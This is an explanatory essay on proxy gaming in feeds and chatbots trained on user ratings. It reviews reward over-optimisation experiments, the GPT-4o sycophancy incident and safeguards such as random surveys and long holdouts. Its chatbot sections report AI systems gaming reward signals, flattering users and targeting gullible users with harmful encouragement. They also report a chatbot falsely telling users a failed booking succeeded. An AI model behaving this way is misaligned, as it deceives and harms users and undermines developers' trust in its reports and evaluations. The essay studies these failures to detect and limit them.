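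In the model in *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), the effort a creator puts into provoking a behaviour is proportional to the behaviour's weight and inversely proportional to how hard it is to provoke. If comments and likes were equally easy to provoke, a weight of 30 on comments and 1 on likes would draw 30 times as much effort into comments. A crude form of this happened on Facebook, where until 2020 a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

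If we ignore how creators respond, the best weight for users in this model is proportional to how well a behaviour indicates value, divided by the variance of the errors in predicting it. If a survey answer is three times as informative as a like but its prediction errors have six times the variance, it should get half the weight. So even a platform that cares only about its users can have good reason to give a survey term a modest weight. Milli and her co-authors applied the method to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, and the weights they chose to benefit users also reduced misinformation. They analysed past data, so creators had no chance to respond.

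Creators could also game a feed ranked by survey answers. Surveys are harder to manipulate than comments because creators can't choose who gets asked. But they could learn which titles, faces or endings get high scores from the model that predicts survey answers, and use more of those whether or not viewers were better off.

### What leaked and selected records can establish

Internal documents are good evidence of what staff measured, proposed and knew at a given time. Without them, outsiders would not know that Facebook had given an angry reaction five times the weight of a like, or that a demotion model had reduced sessions. In 2017 the company told a news site only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

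These records are much poorer evidence of how often such things happened. A whistleblower chooses which files to copy, a journalist chooses which to quote, and lawyers choose the exhibits that help their side. Cases in which the company put wellbeing survey results ahead of retention would make a less striking story and might never come out. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) alleges that Meta deleted research documents. If it did, the surviving records could give too favourable a picture of the company.

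A memo is also one employee's account, so Stepanov's note is good evidence of how she understood Zuckerberg's position but weaker evidence of his reasons. Publishers' complaints can't show how much angrier MSI made posts, because political events and rival platforms were changing at the same time.

None of the documents or testimony described here shows a feed that led to happier survey answers without making people better off. To look for such a case, outsiders would need a full list of the ranking experiments from some period, including the versions that Facebook or Instagram decided not to launch, with each experiment's results for surveys, sessions and general wellbeing.

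## Chatbots trained on user ratings: where over-optimisation has been measured

Experiments on chatbots provide the clearest measurements of *over-optimisation*, the stage at which further gains on a proxy come with losses on the goal. Chatbots, like Facebook's ranker, learn from people's approval. Outside researchers can train their own chatbots, but they can't raise the weight of a survey term in Facebook's ranker and watch what happens to its users.

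To train a chatbot on ratings, developers ask people which of two responses is better, or collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down taps from users. They train a *reward model* to predict these judgements, then adjust the chatbot to get higher predicted ratings. The reward model does the same job as a feed's survey-prediction model.

Chatbots and feeds differ in ways that limit the comparison. A ranker can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its responses, so training can produce text that nobody would have posted, tailored to one person's worries. Chatbot users also decide for themselves when to rate a response, whereas a platform can survey a random sample of users. Finally, training usually rewards a chatbot for one response or a short exchange, while a feed may shape what someone sees for years.

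### A score that rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation on people would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on about 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could measure the gold reward at every stage.

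They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of log (probability of a response now / probability under the starting model)

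KL is an average over the responses the optimised model gives. If each response is ten times as likely as it was before optimisation, KL is log 10, or about 2.3. The distance d is the square root of KL. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero. α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly losses build up. The table uses the best-of-n curve with illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

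| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from six responses achieves three quarters of the available gain. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of responses grows, but choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first response.

If the proxy's errors were random and followed a bell curve, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but keep rising, as in the earlier example with 1,000 posts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to unfamiliar responses. The proxy was trained on ordinary text, and strong selection picks out unusual text that the proxy scores inaccurately.

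One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the highest proxy score went to "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold measure. Among 100, it went to a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold measure. Results for a single question don't follow the smooth curve, however. Among 30,000 responses, the top response by proxy score was a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

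The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising distance from the starting model gave no better trade-off than stopping early.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiment does not account for any gap between what people approve of and what is good for them, which is the main worry with a wellbeing survey.

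### Newer models and more data

The 2022 experiment used language models from the GPT-3 series. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. Their theory predicts that

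best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the limit on KL. When comparisons are scarce, optimising harder doesn't help and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), a formula that accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation and implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak by only about 40%. If feeds behaved the same way, a platform with few survey answers should rely on them lightly, and collecting many more would raise the safe level of optimisation pressure only a little. But the researchers selected from responses a chatbot had already written, and they haven't yet tested the formula by training a chatbot or on human preferences.

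Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in simulations, again with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

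Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which works this way, shows a similar decline when training moves a model far from its starting point. Kuaishou adapted this method for its video ranker, but nobody has published a curve showing whether that system declines in the same way.

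### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, so the team trained a model to predict them. In a live trial, they then compared three versions of the chatbot that gave different weights to predicted hearts, with at least a million user prompts for each.

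| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, although saying goodbye does not make a conversation better. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and at the highest weight it sometimes said it repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

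Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, the prediction model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. That made the model a good tool for comparing ordinary chatbots, but the goodbyes appeared once the team trained a chatbot to raise the score it gave.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Another reward model, not users, produced the score, and Han and colleagues point out that training for one goal leaves less capacity to improve on others. The trial also doesn't show whether the extra cheerfulness was good or bad for people. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what users want.

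Another Meta team saw a real outcome worsen as the proxy score rose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team released eight new versions and tested each against its predecessor for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement.

Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from user traffic, its reward-model score beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Among people who used the chatbots at all, engagement fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated anything above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better. Those versions also used fewer emojis, which version 12 had used heavily, so the limit may not fully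 explain the improvement. The goal was engagement, so these results don't show whether users were better off with version 12.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most serious kinds of gaming in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

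The simulated users discussed personal problems, booked travel, asked for advice about a risky choice or talked about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because these users rewarded support for what they already wanted. When a booking system failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through, which pleased them because they could not see the error. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

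At first, all of the simulated users would reward harmful responses. To make the therapy-style conversations more realistic, the researchers then divided users into a "gameable" group, who would reward such responses, and a group who gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This still happened when those details did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

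Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty) also often failed to detect it. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could have given developers false confidence.
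- They used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that asking a system to explain itself would be a poor check.

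These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harm. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and did not test real users. They rewarded only one or two turns of conversation, and when they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore do not show that planning further ahead makes a chatbot more manipulative, which is the main concern in the simulations of feeds that shift people's preferences.

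### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

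OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The model update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable responses.

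Adding a new term can do this even if the old one stays the same, just as adding a survey term to a feed's value function can change which post ranks first. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

The update generally did well in *offline evaluations*, which score a model on prepared questions before release, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Live trials, or *A/B tests*, suggested that people liked it. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs ratings, so it was checking the update with the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched.

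OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said that problems with personality, honesty or reliability could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. These statements do not commit OpenAI to dropping thumbs data. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, though measuring it might reveal flattery that people enjoy at first and later tire of.

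This is the company's own early assessment, with no sycophancy scores or separate test of the thumbs signal. It is strong evidence that a chatbot can do well with users in a launch test and still have a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a plausible explanation in which people favour agreement when they compare responses, the reward model learns this bias, and training then amplifies it.

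### Do users still reward it?

More recent data suggest that users' approval remains a poor guide to whether a conversation did them good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some, the chatbot emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

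In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A rating given right after the response would not have reflected this regret.

The link between ratings and potential harm is only a correlation, and the people who leave ratings may differ from other users. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the chatbot, its users or the people leaving feedback had changed. The study measures something broader than sycophancy, so it can't show whether developers have reduced sycophancy since the GPT-4o incident.

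### What might carry over to feeds

Choosing posts from a pool is closer to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning on text. If a feed shows the ten highest-scoring posts out of 1,000, each is 100 times as likely to fill a given slot as it would be at random. KL is then log 100, or about 4.6, and its square root, d, is about 2.1. KL can't exceed log 1,000, or about 6.9, without a larger pool, but training can keep moving a chatbot further from where it started. If a survey term has only a small weight in the score, the optimisation pressure on it is weaker still. The peak depends on the quality of the proxy, so we can't tell from the chatbot curves whether any feed has passed it.

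Of the conditions for gaming, the chatbot evidence best supports strong optimisation and goals that the metric leaves out. The gold-model experiments show that stronger optimisation alone can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. In the heart-reaction trial, the reward left out whether the user still needed help, and the chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions. A survey that leaves out news or practical help could have a similar effect on a feed, though not necessarily as large.

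The curves are less informative about heavy-tailed errors, because the gold score could fall either from a few enormous errors on bad responses or from a gradual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text. Text as strange as the tornado answer is less likely to appear in a feed because people write most posts for other people, although creators may learn to write for the ranker's score.

A ranker also can't invent a successful booking or write a message encouraging a tempted person to drink, but it could show that person an existing video that makes light of drinking. Feeds have long histories for each user, so targeting a vulnerable minority is a realistic concern. However, Kuaishou gets fewer than one survey answer per 10,000 views, which may be too few for a model to learn what 2% of its users will reward.

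Engineers who build feeds already take proxy gaming seriously. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender in live use, describes its reward model as susceptible to *reward hacking*, another term for proxy gaming. The team compared training with the reward model to training directly on users' reactions to the recommended videos. Watch time rose by 0.537% with the reward model and 0.610% with direct reactions. Training on real reactions avoids the reward model's errors, but it can't correct for reactions that are a poor guide to what is good for people.

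## Tests and safeguards: how gaming could be detected and limited

The chatbot curves can't show whether a particular feed has passed the point where putting more weight on survey answers does harm. A platform could test this by running several weights side by side and tracking outcomes that its ranking doesn't use.

### A test in a live feed

The platform would randomly assign users to four versions of its feed, with the weight on the survey-prediction model set to zero, its current value, twice that value or four times it. The two higher weights would show how close the current weight is to the point where results start to get worse. They could also make some people worse off, so the platform would need consent and a rule for stopping early.

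Facebook has planned similar ranking tests. An undated internal document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, sets out a one-month comparison of three ways to reduce inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. The plan assigns 3% of users to the three test versions and 1% to a control group.

A separate system would send the survey questions on a random schedule. It would have no access to the ranker's predictions, so no version of the feed could cause more questions to arrive when users felt good. People who stopped opening the app would get the questions by email or text message, because otherwise a version that drove unhappy users away would look better than it was.

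The platform would also follow three *untrained measures*, outcomes it keeps out of training and launch decisions:

- A delayed reflective rating. A few days later, users look again at a random selection of what they saw and say whether each item was worth their time.
- A knowledge test, covering practical and local matters as well as national news.
- A validated wellbeing scale, meaning a set of questions that researchers have already checked against other evidence.

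Researchers combined a live feed with measures like these in the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram, where they invited users to complete five surveys. They predicted that a chronological feed would reduce knowledge of the campaign and recall of recent news, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The news platform described in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* keeps its surveys short by taking one question from each established scale, which makes each answer less precise but may lead more people to finish.

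YouTube already keeps some survey answers out of training so that it can compare its predictions with them. This tests the prediction model, but it can't reveal a flaw in the survey question, because both sets of answers come from the same question.

### What the results could look like

The figures in the table are invented and give the difference, in standard deviations, between each version and the one with no survey term. Scores on the in-feed survey rise in all three cases. The margin of error is about ±0.014.

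| | Present weight | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-feed survey answers | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| Delayed rating: gaming | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Delayed rating: real benefit | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Delayed rating: noise | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

If the system is gaming the metric, the delayed rating falls as the in-feed answers improve. A steady decline across several weights is stronger evidence of gaming than one bad result. If the in-feed answers improve only under the platform's usual trigger rule, and not on the random schedule, that would suggest the improvement came from who answered or when they answered.

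If the delayed rating, knowledge and wellbeing all stay steady or improve, users have probably benefited. If knowledge falls while wellbeing improves, that would show a trade-off rather than clear gaming.

Noise looks like small differences on both sides of zero, in no particular order. This pattern doesn't prove that the survey term is harmless. With 400 answers per group, the margin of error would be about ±0.14, so the test could miss a substantial harm.

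Comparing each of three weights with a weight of zero on three untrained measures gives nine chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would appear significant at the 5% level 37% of the time, even if the weights made no difference. The platform should therefore publish in advance which results would lead it to lower the weight.

### How many answers it takes

The standard formula for comparing two groups is

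answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.02, the result is 39,200. A loss of that size would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 49th percentile. One person would never notice it, but it might matter across hundreds of millions of users.

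The table assumes one answer per 10,000 views, which is roughly what Kuaishou gets.

| Difference to detect | Answers per group | Views per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 63 million |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 392 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.0055 | 518,000 | 5.2 billion |

If people watch 100 videos a day, 280,000 users produce 392 million views in two weeks. A large platform can easily reach that number, so it can collect enough ratings of individual videos. Collecting enough responses to a wellbeing scale is harder, because the scale measures people rather than videos, and more views per person don't add respondents. If 1% of those invited complete it, the platform has to invite 3.9 million people per group.

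If the platform also surveys people before the test and their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, it needs about 25,100 answers per group instead of 39,200. It can also reduce the number by surveying only the users it expects to be harmed. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations for one user in ten averages 0.02 across all users, but a platform that can identify those users beforehand needs only 392 answers from them in each group.

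Short tests miss small harms partly because they collect too few answers and partly because the harm may not have fully developed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes around a month to reach half its final size. If wellbeing declined at the same pace toward an eventual loss of 0.02 standard deviations, a two-week test would capture about 28% of that loss, or 0.0055 standard deviations. Detecting that would take 518,000 answers per group.

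Even a large test can miss effects that spread between people. Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* discusses three experiments that changed some users' Facebook feeds for six weeks and moved political polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they are short and leave the feeds of friends and family unchanged. He still doubts, on other evidence, that social media explains most of the rise in American polarisation. The same argument applies to wellbeing, though the multiplier could be quite different.

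### Two results that reversed

Results can also reverse over time, as in the Facebook and YouTube cases described earlier. With fewer penalties for low-quality content, Facebook users were more active after a month but less active after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest effect came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and "adsfarm" content.

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time at first and raised it later. In its own account, YouTube mentions only the gain, which it gives as 0.5% over two and a half months.

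A two-week launch test that judged changes by usage would probably have favoured clickbait at Facebook and rejected the demotion at YouTube. An experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, suggests why. When Microsoft deliberately made the results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

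Such reversals seem to be unusual. Most participants at the 2026 workshop did not consider them a common problem and suspected that they are overstated in publications because they make interesting stories. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But a comparison that ends at two months can't detect a reversal that takes two years. Participants also said reversals are more likely in a few areas, including changes to content quality signals, which have a similar role in ranking to predicted survey answers.

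The Facebook and YouTube results concern use, not wellbeing. Facebook users who became less active may have grown tired of clickbait or found something better to do, and extra watch time on YouTube is equally ambiguous. The reversals show that early results can mislead a company even about its preferred metric, for which it has excellent data. There is little published evidence about how effects on wellbeing develop. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* notes that little or no research covers how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts.

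### When the ranker learns from a safeguard

A feature intended to protect users can also change the ranker. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that encouraged users to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest.

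Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on their interest. The campaign produced new data, and the ranker then recommended more celebrity content.

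A test that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting change. The study also shows a problem with the four-version test, because a ranker that learns from all four groups at once can carry the effects of one group's weight into the other groups. The platform could avoid this by training a separate ranker for each group, but that would cost more and leave each ranker with less data.

### Random questions and several measures

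Separating survey scheduling from ranking is the safeguard with the clearest justification. It removes the easiest way to raise a score without improving anything, and Meta has already placed surveys at random on a large feed. The drawback is that surveys interrupt people at bad moments more often. Separation also doesn't correct for non-response or stop a ranker from selecting posts that people overrate.

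Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. YouTube lets other considerations overrule satisfaction because viewers may report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. Human evaluators assess whether such videos are accurate, and YouTube uses their judgements to train a model that demotes the worst. This protects against pleasing falsehoods, but it gives the company more power to decide what is good for people. It also wouldn't catch a harmless clip that displaces something useful.

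Averages can hide harm to a minority, so some measures should track outcomes for the people most affected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that was intended to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user.

### Limits on weight and on changing tastes

Capping the survey weight limits how strongly the ranker favors posts that the model overrates. The evidence for this is indirect. In Meta's chatbot trial, the higher weight on predicted hearts produced more needless goodbyes than the lower one, and Milli and colleagues' model gives less weight to signals that are hard to predict.

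In their model, how easily creators can manipulate a signal doesn't affect the best weight for users, because the two competing creators put in equal effort and cancel each other out. Both creators are worse off, since their effort gains them nothing. On a real feed, some creators are much better at manipulation than others, so a platform would be unwise to ignore it when setting the weight. The main drawback of a low cap is the benefit lost if the survey was a good guide all along, which the four-version test could measure.

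Only simulations, such as the one by Carroll and colleagues, support penalizing recommenders for shifting preferences. A penalty requires an estimate of what people would have wanted under another feed, and in that simulation the estimates understated the damage. A penalty could also block useful discoveries. If Luo and colleagues are right, the celebrity clips revealed a taste people already had, but the ranker's data may not distinguish this from a taste the clips created.

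### Buttons for users

User controls let people correct the feed themselves. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested several of YouTube's controls with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, three of them political, and then repeatedly tried one way of removing that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

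The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% did not know the button existed. Those who knew about it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. They thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, but the button worked better for the automated accounts.

Few people use such controls. Most platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues reported that only a few percent of users did, though one had shown that better prompting and placement could raise participation up to tenfold. Controls are weakest against low-information content, because users cannot recover the news it displaced by clicking "Not interested" on something they enjoyed.

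### Holdouts that last a year

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents proposals from an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre. It calls for every platform to keep a holdout group of users for at least 12 months and to start a new one each year. The holdout group's feed would stay as it was at the start, except for changes that prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would compare the group's retention, survey answers and measures such as wellbeing with those of everyone else, and publish the totals. The holdout group would also include extra people from populations at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest users.

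This proposal has the best evidence on duration, since comparisons lasting months or years revealed both reversals. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". But a year-long holdout measures the combined effect of every change, so a faster app could hide the harm from a heavier survey weight. To isolate the effect of the survey term, a platform would need another group that gets the current feed without it. At Kuaishou, where no single weight controls the survey's influence, this would mean training a second ranker without the survey answers.

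Holdouts also deny some people improvements, which matters more the longer they last. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a test that limits this harm by delaying enforcement against rule-breaking content for no more than seven days to measure what enforcement achieves. The limit protects users, but so short a test cannot be used to measure effects over a year.

A company could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one. For example, it could stop retraining the old feed's models, leaving the holdout users with stale recommendations. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both feeds.

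### Publishing the metrics

*Better Feeds* also asks platforms to disclose the data and weights in their rankers, the metrics they use for long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain their recommenders. Yet according to Moehring and colleagues, the disclosures contain almost nothing about how platforms evaluate their recommenders, and only TikTok and Snap disclose anything about how they weight signals.

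Raw weights can mislead because they depend on the units of measurement. If a platform gives each predicted minute of watching a weight of 2, switching to seconds changes the weight to 1/30 but leaves the order of the feed the same. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If predictions have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, or 180 seconds, the result is 6 in either unit.

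To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the list each weight falls into. This would reveal whether survey answers matter more than likes, but a platform might double its survey weight without moving it into another quarter. For rankers without a simple formula, platforms would instead explain how they built the labels or rewards used in training.

Disclosing team metrics may reveal more, because it would show whether anyone's pay depends on the survey score. A company could publish one set of metrics and use another internally, so this too would need an audit. Disclosure might also help creators work out what to exploit, and in the United States it could face First Amendment challenges. No trial has tested the proposals as a package, so the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives.

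### When the check becomes a target

One objection to any check that influences launches is that it will become a target too. If a platform approves only changes that raise the delayed rating, its staff will start to select for whatever raises that rating, such as videos that people remember fondly but that did them no good.

Chance alone can create the appearance of progress. Suppose engineers test 1,000 changes that have no effect on the delayed rating, with 39,200 answers in each group. About 25 will show a statistically significant gain, averaging 0.017 standard deviations. If the platform launches those 25 and adds up their measured gains, the rating will seem to have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations, though nothing has improved. A thousand tests is a realistic number, since platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson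 and colleagues. A holdout would expose the error, because new answers from users with and without the changes would show no gain.

If a platform never used the check in its decisions, the check would stay reliable but wouldn't protect users. The platform can reduce the pressure to game the delayed rating by using it only to block changes that clearly lower it, without rewarding changes that raise it. It can also reserve another measure, such as the wellbeing scale, for the yearly holdout, and let an outside body choose some of the questions. Changing the questions makes them harder to target, but it also makes results harder to compare across years.

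Moehring and colleagues want the holdout results to become a target, since they expect companies to compete to show that their changes made users more satisfied. They rely on audits to keep the results trustworthy, and on surveys by public authorities, which need no data from the platforms. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online. A company could still try to influence the answers, but it couldn't choose who gets asked or when. It would also see the survey results far less often than those of its own launch tests, so its staff would have fewer chances to select changes that improve them.
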